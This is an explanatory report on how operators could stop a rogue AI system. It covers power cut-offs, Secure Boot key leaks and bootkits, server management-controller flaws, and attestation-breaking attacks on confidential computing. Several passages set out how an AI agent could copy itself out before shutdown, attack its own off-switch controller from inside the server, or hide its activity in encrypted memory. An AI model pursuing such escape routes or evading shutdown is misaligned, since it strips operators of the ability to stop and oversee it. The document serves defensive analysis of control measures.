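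Colgan and colleagues concede at the start that cutting the power, like any local switch, is unlikely to work if a system can restart on other computers before people detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and they confine their analysis to agents that can't.

Operators might have only minutes to cut the power before an AI model copies itself to another site. If the files needed to run the model take up one terabyte and the data centre's outgoing connection carries 10 gigabits per second, copying them takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A site that loses its main supply and runs on diesel for 24 hours, as the off-grid one in Virginia did when its turbines failed, would give the model time to make more than a hundred copies. If the operator had limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, a single copy would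 take about 22 hours, and a person with access to the right breaker could easily cut the power before it finished.

The files are useless without suitable chips to run them on, which favours the defenders. A very large model needs specialised hardware, whose owner may notice unauthorised use. However, an agent that uses a model over the internet has much less to move. It may be only a small program with some notes and passwords, and it can restart on an ordinary rented server as long as the company hosting the model keeps answering its requests. Cutting the power to the agent's first server would then achieve almost nothing, but the company hosting the model could stop the agent by closing its account, if it knew which account the agent was using.

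Once copies of an AI have spread, the remaining options are drastic. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND Corporation paper, Vermeer (2025) examines three responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has fewer targets to attack.

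*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls faster shutdown of servers and data centres a possible "minor palliative" for AI systems whose power grows before people notice. That seems right for a system that has already spread, but too pessimistic for the agent on rented servers. In that case, a faster shutdown could prevent further break-ins at hundreds of organisations, and the main obstacles are contracts and court procedure, which people can change in advance.

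Cutting grid power first warns the agent that somebody is trying to stop it, and the agent can still copy itself out because a data centre on backup power normally keeps its internet connection. An operator can prevent the copying by disconnecting the network cables before opening the breakers, as long as no copy has already left.

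## Signed boot firmware on PCs and servers

When a server starts, its firmware chooses which program to run first. Malware called a bootkit takes over at this point, before the operating system loads, and can turn off the system's defences. A bootkit on an AI server could remove any limits that the server's software places on a model. Most modern PCs and many servers guard against bootkits with Secure Boot, a form of signed boot that is part of the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), the industry standard for this firmware.

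The best-known ways to bypass Secure Boot use leaked keys, or old programs that have known flaws but still carry a valid signature, so attackers don't have to break the cryptography.

### Who holds which key

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy of keys. The platform key is at the top and usually belongs to the company that made the machine. The key enrolment keys are below it, and Microsoft normally holds one, while the maker may hold another. Anyone with an enrolment key can change two lists stored in the firmware, one of allowed software and one of forbidden software. The firmware starts a program only if the allowed list covers it and the forbidden list does not.

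Secure Boot can't protect the firmware that performs its checks. Many Intel machines therefore have an earlier check called Boot Guard, in which the processor verifies the firmware against a value the maker burned into the hardware. Some servers use a separate management chip for a similar check.

| Link | Who controls it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard key | Machine's maker | Thieves published MSI's keys (2023) |
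| Platform key | Usually the machine's maker | Makers shipped a supplier's test keys (PKfail, 2024) |
| Enrolment key | Microsoft, often the maker too | Microsoft's 2011 certificate expired (2026) |
| Allowed list | Microsoft and the maker | It covered 11 forgotten programs with old flaws (2026) |
| Forbidden list | Mainly Microsoft | It left out flawed copies of a Windows program (BlackLotus, 2023) |

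The allowed list is mostly certificates, each of which allows everything signed with a particular key. According to Microsoft, every Windows system with Secure Boot enabled carries the same three certificates. One is for changes to the lists, another is for Windows, and the third is for other companies' software, including the programs that start Linux. A PC can therefore start almost any mainstream operating system. But if Microsoft signs a flawed program for one small company, an attacker can use that program on nearly every PC in the world.

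### Test keys in 813 products

The firmware security company Binarly discovered PKfail while adding a feature to its scanning software. Its researchers noticed that the platform key on some devices had "DO NOT TRUST" in its name (Binarly, 2025). American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes firmware for many computer brands, had supplied the key as a default for testing, and SecurityWeek reports that several major manufacturers sold machines without replacing it.

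The private half of one AMI key leaked in 2022 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. MalwareTips' *Secure Boot is completely broken on 200+ models*, which reproduces a news report from July 2024, says Binarly found this key on 215 devices, then found another 21 test keys on more than 300 other models. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) counts 813 products in total, so either "more than 300" was well below the true number or the two sources count products differently. According to Binarly, the problem had lasted for over a decade.

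Owners then checked their own machines and found more affected devices. Binarly's conference slides, *PKfail* (2024), report test keys in servers, cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines. One previously unseen key came from the server maker Supermicro. Binarly also received 61 firmware files that contained a test key from Insyde, another firmware supplier. Some of these files were for devices still on sale.

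Someone who has the private half of a machine's platform key and privileged access to the machine can make it trust any boot program. The maker can fix the flaw with a firmware update that installs a proper key, and a skilled owner can replace the key directly. Pagani writes in *The Aftershocks of PKfail* (2024) that the flaw at first had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which many companies use to decide what to patch. It received one after Binarly demonstrated the problem publicly.

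A customer could have spotted the fault by reading the key's name. Remote attestation might not have detected it, because the test key was part of the official firmware, so a verifier using the maker's reference values would have found a match.

### Stolen keys and values burned into chips

In March 2023 the extortion group Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* says the group demanded $4 million and later began publishing the files. They included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Binarly (2023) later put the Boot Guard figure at 166. Intel told the technology site ServeTheHome that it was investigating researchers' claims (*Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked*, 2023).

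A thief with these keys can sign altered firmware so that it looks genuine. Installing it on a machine normally also requires administrator rights or physical access. Stuxnet similarly used signatures from two hardware companies, and Verisign revoked the certificates within months.

MSI had no such remedy for the Boot Guard keys. The only complete repair is to replace the hardware, because the key hash is burned into it, which stops an attacker from replacing the hash but also keeps MSI from easily changing it. Affected machines will keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key, and MSI may have to sign its own updates with that key too.

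Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* reported that experts feared long-lasting damage, and later data support this. When Binarly sorted firmware by release date, the share using leaked Boot Guard keys peaked around 2023, after the leaks at MSI and another manufacturer, LCFC. Some firmware released in 2025 still used them. By then the laptop maker Clevo had also leaked its private keys by including them in a firmware update package (Binarly, 2025).

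### An old program with a valid signature

BlackLotus is a bootkit that criminals advertised for $5,000 from October 2022. It bypassed signed boot without a stolen key by carrying its own copy of an old Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. Microsoft had fixed a flaw in the boot manager, known as Baton Drop, in January 2022, but the old copies still had valid signatures, and Microsoft had not added them to the forbidden list. WeLiveSecurity's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit myth confirmed* (2023) reports that the malware could run even on fully updated Windows 11 machines, because the attacker could replace the corrected boot manager with the old one.

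An attacker needed administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus, so it was a way to stay on a machine and avoid detection after breaking in by other means. According to Microsoft, its next steps included turning off disk encryption and antivirus software. It also added its own key to those the machine trusted. Secure Boot then appeared to be working, a state that the US National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) calls "silently poisoned".

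Measured boot did better against BlackLotus than signed boot. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores the start-up measurements. It records nothing unusual while the attacker installs the malware, but the measurements change at the next restart. The NSA points out that a network that requires attestation could then refuse to admit the infected machine until somebody had wiped it and reinstalled everything.

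### Why Microsoft spread revocation over years

The NSA warned that the list of forbidden boot managers didn't have room for every vulnerable copy, so the makers of BlackLotus could switch to one that wasn't on it. In May 2023 Microsoft tried blocking most of the vulnerable boot managers by version number and listing only the rest. Ogbuanya (2024), in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, writes that Microsoft then found several ways around this protection. Microsoft decided to revoke the 2011 certificate used to sign every Windows boot manager, including those without the vulnerability.

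That solves the problem of space, but the steps must happen in the right order. A machine first needs the new certificate, issued in 2023, and then a boot manager signed under it. If the revocation comes before these, the machine won't start. Recovery discs, memory sticks and the servers that supply start-up programs over a network also need the new boot manager before the revocation. A network server can't switch to it until every machine that depends on that server trusts the new certificate. Large groups of servers often start over a network, so this problem affects data centres as well as offices.

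Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023, since updated) lists machines that can't safely apply the revocation. Some HP computers need new firmware first, and certain VMware virtual machines fail to start afterwards. Microsoft's software enforces the right order of steps, but the firmware on some devices fails to process the update. The revocation can't be undone while Secure Boot stays on, even by reformatting the disk.

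| Date | Microsoft's step |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Corrects the flaw in new boot managers |
| May 2023 | Offers a first protection, which customers must switch on |
| April 2024 | Offers revocation of the whole certificate, for testing |
| July 2024 | Encourages customers to begin using it |
| No date as of August 2026 | Revokes the certificate automatically, with no way to opt out |

Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice of the last step, which therefore can't happen before 2027, five years after the original fix.

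If revocation left one machine in a thousand unable to start, a company with 50,000 PCs would have 50 to repair by hand, and 100,000 out of 100 million PCs would fail. The owner of each PC would notice this false trip immediately and know whom to blame, while a bootkit may go unnoticed for years. So Microsoft has a strong incentive to revoke slowly, even if bootkits do more harm.

Microsoft has also added a more compact form of revocation for future flaws. The firmware stores a minimum version number, and a new boot manager won't run if its own number is lower. This one number can replace a long list of revoked boot managers. The old boot managers don't check this number, however, so a machine that still trusts the 2011 certificate remains exposed to them.

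### The certificates expire

Microsoft's 2011 certificates all expired in 2026. Notebookcheck gives the dates as 24 June for the certificate for changes to the lists, 27 June for the one for other companies' software, and 19 October for the one for the Windows boot manager. Four certificates from 2023 replace these three because Microsoft split the certificate for other companies' software into two. A server's owner can now trust the firmware on an add-on card without trusting every boot program from another company. The new certificates began reaching PCs through Windows Update in January.

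Machines that missed the replacement certificates kept working. Firmware doesn't reject a boot program just because its signing certificate has expired, and the machines still receive ordinary Windows updates. But they stop receiving security fixes for the start-up process, as Maldonado (2026) explains in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*. Their lists of forbidden boot programs no longer change, so a program that Microsoft revokes next year will still run on them.

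Microsoft chose to let old machines keep starting after expiry, which is the opposite of fail-closed. If expiry had stopped them from starting, it would have removed the flawed programs all at once, but it would also have disabled every computer whose owner had missed an update.

Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* says that unsupported systems won't receive the new certificates, including Windows 10 PCs whose owners haven't signed up for extended updates. There seems to be no public count of the machines without the new certificates, so outsiders can't tell how many a future revocation would reach. A company can check its own machines with commands Microsoft publishes, which show whether a machine has the new certificate and has revoked the old one.

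### Attacks and flaws found in 2026

In October 2026, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) described a successor to BlackLotus that used the same flaw. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that attackers had deployed it early that year against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. The attackers had already gained administrator rights, but Kaspersky did not specify how.

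Microsoft had fixed the flaw four years earlier, but the attack still worked on machines with the fix if organisations had not carried out the separate manual steps that revoke the old certificate. Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers expected this and considered it worth studying BlackLotus and building a copy. Revoking the certificate would block the malware, but its expiry on 19 October did not.

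Another weakness was the certificate for other companies' software. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identifies 11 old shims, small programs that Microsoft signs so that other systems, such as Linux, can start under Secure Boot. The shims came from products including diagnostic tools and Linux distributions, and some of their flaws were about ten years old. An attacker with enough access could copy one to any machine that trusted the certificate, whatever its operating system. ESET reported the shims on 16 February, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, after one postponement. The certificate for changing the lists began to expire fifteen days later, so these revocations were among the last that many neglected PCs could receive.

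Servers had a separate problem in September. BugsToday's *Secure Boot Can Be Bypassed From UEFI Shell* (2026) describes a warning about firmware from AMI and Insyde, as well as firmware on Cisco's UCS servers. The firmware includes a diagnostic tool that should be unavailable while Secure Boot is on, but some versions failed to block it completely. An attacker needs local or physical access to exploit this. The fix is to update the firmware and disable the tool where nobody needs it.

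### What signed boot still prevents

Secure Boot has arguably made bootkits much harder to write. Anyone with administrator rights can replace the boot program on a machine without it, but on a machine with it they need a leaked key or a flawed program that is still trusted. Revocation can remove trust in the flawed program. More than a decade after Microsoft issued its 2011 certificates, ESET called BlackLotus the first bootkit found in real use that could bypass Secure Boot. The NSA advises against turning Secure Boot off on any recent machine.

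The long gap before BlackLotus is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary antivirus software may be unable to detect a bootkit. Secure Boot made bootkits more expensive to develop, but once someone had developed BlackLotus, other criminals could buy it for $5,000. SecurityWeek notes that this price bought abilities that people had associated with governments.

None of these failures involved breaking a signature scheme. PKfail and the leaks at MSI and Clevo came from careless handling of keys. BlackLotus, BlackX and the forgotten shims depended on flaws in signed programs, and the server problem was a programming mistake in the firmware. The defenders' claim that most of the trouble lay in key handling therefore holds only if key handling includes revocation. Even then, the claim gives operators limited reassurance, since a stolen key lets an attacker into a machine as surely as broken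 cryptography would.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from NSA trials of machines that trusted only keys and programs the agency had chosen itself. These machines blocked threats like BlackLotus before anyone had discovered them, because their allowed lists never included the flawed Microsoft programs. The NSA doesn't recommend this setup for most organisations because it takes too much work, and administrators can automate it on only a narrow selection of workstations and servers.

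An AI company with thousands of identical servers is better placed than an office with forty kinds of laptop. Owners of machines that run only Linux can also defeat BlackLotus without a long forbidden list, by no longer trusting the 2011 Windows certificate. But when the NSA wrote its guide, the leading versions of Linux still needed Microsoft's separate certificate for other companies' software, and the forgotten shims relied on the 2011 version of that certificate.

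### Suppliers, insiders and AI agents

A company that buys a server also depends on the people who guard the keys at the manufacturer and the firmware supplier. AMI gave its test keys to customers and prospective customers, so employees of many firms could have copied them without breaking in. Choosing a different brand might not have helped, because the affected manufacturers included HP and Lenovo.

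Makers can keep a private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without ever releasing the key. Thieves who copy a maker's files, as happened at MSI, would then not get the key. An employee with permission to use the module could still sign malware, so the maker should also require a second person to approve each signature. An AI company that replaces Microsoft's keys with its own needs the same precautions, because thieves would then have a reason to steal its keys.

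An AI agent may be able to get past signed boot without help from a thief or corrupt employee. Some agents have administrator rights so that they can install software and manage machines, and BlackLotus required only those rights. Operators can confine such an agent to a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Virtual machines have simulated boot firmware, and the NSA says BlackLotus can infect them too. The infection would give the agent control of the virtual machine, but the agent would still have to break out of it to reach the server's own firmware.

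## The management controllers inside servers

A baseboard management controller is a small, separate computer inside a server that lets staff manage the server remotely. Nearly every server in a data centre has one. As TechSpot explains, the controller has its own firmware, operating system and network address, and it keeps working when the server is off or has crashed. Administrators use it to restart the server, install updates and replace the operating system. It is the remote off switch for most AI servers, but anyone who takes over the controller can also control the server.

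### An off switch that runs software

A controller is more convenient than a circuit breaker for stopping an AI system. Without travelling to the building, one administrator can turn off a single server and leave the others running, or turn off thousands with a short script. AI data centres also use the controllers to monitor the temperature and power draw of their chips, according to *A Historic First*, a post by the firmware security company Eclypsium.

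Unlike a breaker, the controller can be attacked through its login, its network, its firmware or the account of anyone allowed to use it. An attacker who controls it can turn servers off when people need them, or block an order to stop. The controller also reports whether the server is off, so a compromised one could report a shutdown that never happened. A power meter on the rack would give operators a separate check. If the controller breaks down, the server usually keeps running, so the switch isn't fail-closed.

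A server's operating system can usually communicate with the controller over an internal connection. An AI agent with administrator rights on the server could therefore try to attack the controller, which serves as its off switch, without crossing a network.

### The AMI flaw of 2025

MegaRAC is controller software from AMI, the company whose test keys ended up in finished PCs and servers. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC's login check (CVE-2024-54085) that could give an attacker full administrative control without a password. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible, and quotes Eclypsium's finding that an attack could come over the network or from the server itself.

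Someone with that control could install malware, alter the firmware, permanently damage the hardware with excessive voltage or restart the server endlessly. Eclypsium warns that an attacker might spread from one controller to others on the same management network and trap thousands of servers in restart loops that staff could end only by going to the machines.

Suppose a technician needs 15 minutes to repair each server by hand. A site with 10,000 servers would need 2,500 hours of work, or more than five days for 20 technicians working around the clock. Opening the breakers would stop the restarts in minutes but would not shorten the repairs.

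AMI released a fix on 11 March, but owners had to wait for their server's maker to adapt it. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise issued an update in March for a server used in AI work. Lenovo took until 17 April, and Asus's updates for four motherboards were only a few weeks old in late June. Other companies known to use the software include AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Huawei, Nvidia and Supermicro, though only some versions contained the flaw. Dell uses its own controller software and was unaffected. Installing such an update typically means taking the server out of service, so a company in the middle of a long training run has a reason to wait.

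On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first flaw in a management controller to be listed. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives federal agencies until 16 July to act, 127 days after AMI's fix. The listing doesn't show how many attacks there were or whether any reached AI servers.

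Eclypsium's researchers found the flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar flaw from 2023. SecurityWeek could not tell whether that fix was incomplete or the new flaw was separate.

### Supermicro's three repairs

Supermicro's controllers are supposed to accept only signed firmware. In January 2025 the company disclosed that altered firmware could pass the signature check on roughly 100 motherboard models. The flaw was in the code that applied the cryptography to an update, not in the cryptography itself. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the discovery to Alexander Tereshkin, a security researcher at Nvidia.

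The repair took three attempts. Binarly bypassed the first fix, and Supermicro issued a second in September 2025, along with a fix for a similar flaw that Binarly had found on other boards. Binarly then bypassed both of those. Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026, which Ivanov (2026) tested in *Have you patched?* and confirmed to work. The first two attempts had blocked the specific alterations that researchers reported but still allowed others.

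An attacker needed administrator rights on the controller to install the altered firmware, so Supermicro scored the flaws found by Binarly at 7.2 out of 10. That requirement protects less than it seems to, because an attacker could get the rights through a flaw like AMI's. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* points out that an attacker could also trick a legitimate administrator into installing the file, which would make the administrator an unwitting insider, like the contractors at Natanz. Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use of the flaws.

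Some of the affected boards had a root-of-trust feature meant to protect the controller's start-up. Ivanov tested this feature on one board, and Binarly's altered firmware ran whether or not it was on.

Ivanov has two reservations about the final repair. Supermicro still signs with the same key, so its old, flawed firmware still carries valid signatures and only the new checks stop someone from reinstalling it. On one board, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of the protected area used before, so an attacker who has already taken over the controller might bypass them.

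Owners of AI servers have begun to look for such flaws themselves. In a later bulletin, Supermicro credited staff at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, with finding another flaw that could let an attacker with administrator rights permanently compromise the controller.

### An implant that faked its updates

In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that ran inside the management controllers of HP servers. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that attackers had used it to erase the servers of Iranian organisations. According to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, Amnpardaz first saw it in 2020, and only in Iran.

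Reinstalling the server's operating system did not remove iLOBleed, because it was not stored there. Security software on the server could not detect it either. The implant also blocked the obvious remedy, installing new controller firmware, and falsely reported that the update had succeeded, displaying the new version number. Stuxnet had deceived the staff at Natanz in much the same way.

The attackers made one visible mistake by not copying the design of the newer login page. An infected controller therefore reported the latest version but displayed an outdated screen, as Secplicity explains. Amnpardaz also published checksums, short values like hashes, for owners to compare with their own firmware. The comparison is reliable only if the owner reads the firmware without going through the infected controller.

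Security Affairs quotes Amnpardaz as saying that firmware upgrades could not remove the implant. An owner would therefore have to visit the server, either to replace the hardware or to write clean firmware by a route the implant doesn't control, such as directly to the memory chip.

HPE (2022) states that the underlying flaw affected only the fourth generation of the controller and that the company had corrected it in 2017. Installing the update could therefore have kept the attackers out, but only if it was done before they arrived, because after that the update would have appeared to work without changing anything.

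### Old flaws and separate networks

In joint guidance, CISA (2023) and the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that owners often overlook strong login details, firmware updates and network separation, which are simple and standard ways to protect controllers. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in the agency's announcement that attackers could use a controller to run a critical server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools.

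Three years later, HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, presented two large scans at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot reports these results:

| Where Moore looked | Controllers found | Share with at least one critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | More than 86,000 | 54% |
| Inside corporate networks | 126,761 | Nearly 29% |

As many as 75,000 of the controllers on the public internet had a flaw from 2013 that can expose administrators' passwords. That is far more than 54% of the controllers, so the count of critical flaws evidently excludes this one. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands*, reports that another group of researchers counted just over 36,000 controllers with what appears to be the same flaw. The two groups may have scanned differently.

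runZero sells software for finding such weaknesses, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Moore also released a free scanner that lets owners check their own machines. The scans covered servers of every kind, and big AI companies may guard theirs better than average. But the hardware in AI servers has had flaws too. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in data-centre controllers, and nine working attacks they built to test them. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced corrections for the controllers in its own DGX and HGX machines, which are made for AI work.

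runZero advises owners to keep controllers off the internet and, if complete isolation isn't feasible, to limit access to a dedicated management network or a secure connection. This has a second benefit for stopping an AI system. If the controllers have their own network, staff can disconnect the AI from everything else, so that it can't copy itself out, and still send the command to shut down. If both share one network, disconnecting it also cuts off the remote switch.

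Moore also recommends separating the controllers from one another, so that a compromised one can't attack the rest, and blocking the server's operating system from reaching its own controller. Blocking that access may be the most valuable measure on the list for an AI company, because a separate network doesn't stop an agent that attacks from inside the server. It is less convenient for administrators, who then have to do all their work on the controller over the management network.

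### Caliptra and open roots of trust

Someone checking for an implant like iLOBleed needs a report on the controller's firmware that the firmware can't falsify. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, AI chips and storage drives to produce such reports. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as its founding companies. Caliptra's circuit design, firmware and specification are public, so outsiders can inspect a component that manufacturers usually keep secret.

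Caliptra gives a chip an identity and measures the firmware it starts. The second version of the CHIPS Alliance specification adds standard ways to update firmware and to recover a chip after a failure. Recovery matters in cases like iLOBleed, where the infected firmware controlled its own replacement.

A correctly built root of trust of this kind, in the controller's own chip, would probably have helped with two of the three cases.

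| Case | Link that failed | Access the attacker needed | What a measurement would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | The login check | A connection to the controller, but no password | Nothing wrong, because the flawed firmware was genuine |
| Supermicro | The signature check on updates | Administrator rights, or a deceived administrator | Altered firmware |
| iLOBleed | Controller firmware without the 2017 correction | A way to reach the controller | Altered firmware |

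A measurement would expose an AMI attacker only if they also changed the firmware. Someone who just logged in and turned off the servers, or stopped others from turning them off, would leave every hash unchanged.

Public code can contain serious mistakes too. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a runZero disclosure from September, describes critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to software such as MegaRAC, including a way to bypass the login. The CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to use Caliptra's reference code unmodified, so one overlooked flaw could affect chips from several competing companies. The specification doesn't cover how each manufacturer builds the design into its silicon, so buyers still have to trust the manufacturer to do that correctly.

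There is little evidence of adoption in AI servers. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* named the chip companies Marvell and Nuvoton as likely adopters, but found no announced product lines and expected progress to speed up in 2026. Axiado, which makes server-control chips, offers the first version of Caliptra as an option. According to an announcement in CIO Influence, the company demonstrated its control cards on servers with Nvidia's GB200 AI chips, but that doesn't show that customers run them. Microsoft has designed its own more secure controller, Hydra, with Nuvoton.

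Developers were still working on Caliptra in October 2026, when the CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an industry conference included sessions on testing its components and on distributing keys securely inside a chip. Caliptra is part of the silicon, so owners can't add it to existing servers. Those servers will keep their present controllers until somebody replaces them, so their operators also need a hard-wired power cut-off that works when the controllers don't respond.

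## Attestation of AI chips and the physical attacks of 2025

Recent AI chips from Nvidia can sign a report on their own state, and so can the processors that send them work. A remote user can use the two reports together to check what an AI server is running before trusting it with secrets. In September and October 2025, researchers in Europe and the United States defeated the protections behind such reports with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers had to open the server, and the makers of the processors replied that they had never promised protection against that.

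### Keeping secrets from the owner of the server

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything in its memory, including customers' files and the weights of any AI model on it. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine with a key that the host's software never holds, so the cloud company's administrators see only scrambled data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. An older Intel product, SGX, protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines.

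Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia extended the protection to them with its H100 chip. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an H100 can use it only in a server whose processor offers a feature like TDX or SEV-SNP. The H100 encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

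The same encryption can hide an AI system's activity from people who need to monitor it. If a rogue agent ran inside a confidential virtual machine on rented servers, the data center's operator could not read the memory to see what the agent was doing, but could still cut the power.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI model on a rented Blackwell server to summarise a patient's record. Neither the hospital nor the model's developer trusts the company that owns the server.

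When the server starts, the GPU checks the signatures on its own firmware, and the processor sets up a confidential virtual machine and measures the software it loads. The GPU then has to prove it is genuine. For this, Nvidia gives every GPU a secret key fixed in the hardware and a matching certificate. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a chain of five certificates that connects the chip to Nvidia's root certificate. The GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its report, so altered firmware would produce a different key. A verifier checks the certificates, the signature, and the firmware and driver identified in the report. If everything passes, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

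The GPU's report doesn't cover the software in the virtual machine, so the verifier also needs the processor's report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell set-up in which the remote party checks an Intel report on the virtual machine and Nvidia's report on the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after both checks succeed.

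The developer stores the model's weights encrypted, and its key server sends the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, which sells such systems, explains that a separate key server is necessary because the processor's memory key is lost at each restart, so the machine needs some way to get its long-lived secrets back.

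The hospital runs its own check and then sends the record over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine decrypts the record and encrypts it again to send it to the GPU. The summary comes back by the same route. If everything works, the server's owner never sees the record, the weights or the summary.

### What an inspector could confirm from outside

A regulator could use the same two reports to confirm, without visiting the building, that the virtual machine had loaded an approved model and a program that limits the model's use, such as a filter on dangerous requests.

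The key server also gives people a slow way to stop a model. If the developer, or a regulator who shares control of the server, refuses to release the key, the machine can't reload the weights after its next restart. Until then, it keeps working because the key is in its memory, unless its chips also need a licence that must be renewed regularly.

Attestation covers only the machines that report, so a developer could send accurate attestations from a thousand servers and run an unapproved model on a thousand others. This is the best argument for adding tamper-evident cameras and access logs to the attestations, as Aarne proposed in May 2025, and letting third parties see all of these records. Cameras could show how many racks the building holds and who has opened them.

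In Aarne's view, AI companies could then prove to regulators that they were meeting security requirements continuously, instead of at an annual audit. They could also prove that a model writes out its reasoning in words people can read, which some researchers would like governments to require. This would prove only how the model was designed, so the model could still write misleading reasoning.

Aarne expects some companies to want this anyway, because verifiable data centres win customers' trust and make it safer to place chips abroad. Much of what the proposal needs already exists in some form, but the technology is unfinished, and governments can't require it or sign agreements about it until someone writes precise standards.

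### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three attacks of autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. In each attack, the encryption protecting that memory failed.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
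| Products | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Read protected data | Forged Intel attestations | Forged Intel attestations, misused an Nvidia one, read protected data on AMD |

The Belgian university KU Leuven reported that Battering RAM leaves no trace and needs only limited access to the server's motherboard, which maintenance staff might have. Its announcement describes data theft but not false attestations. Those came from a different attack, WireTap, which extracted the key that an Intel server uses to sign its reports, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

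Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. Four weeks later, TEE.fail extended WireTap to the current type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

Earlier work had put the price of the equipment for this attack at around $170,000, which would have limited it to governments and well-funded laboratories. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) built theirs from second-hand parts and say that hobbyists could do the same. They took an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

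The most worrying result for AI is that Chuang and colleagues could run AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. They forged the processor's report, which let them present an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it came from another, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. An AI server's attestation is therefore only as secure as the weaker of these two chips.

A key stolen from one server can also sign false reports for other machines. A company could therefore deceive an inspector without tampering with its monitored data centre. It could buy a separate server, extract the key elsewhere, and use it to sign reports for any machine. Intel could revoke the key only if somebody discovered the theft.

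### What the makers promised and what customers assumed

Intel announced that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel may have had little choice. It told the researchers that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as people use those chips.

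The maker partly decides which attacks count as out of scope. In December 2025, AMD began releasing fixes for another attack that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD said this attack also fell outside what SEV-SNP promises, but released the fixes as an extra precaution.

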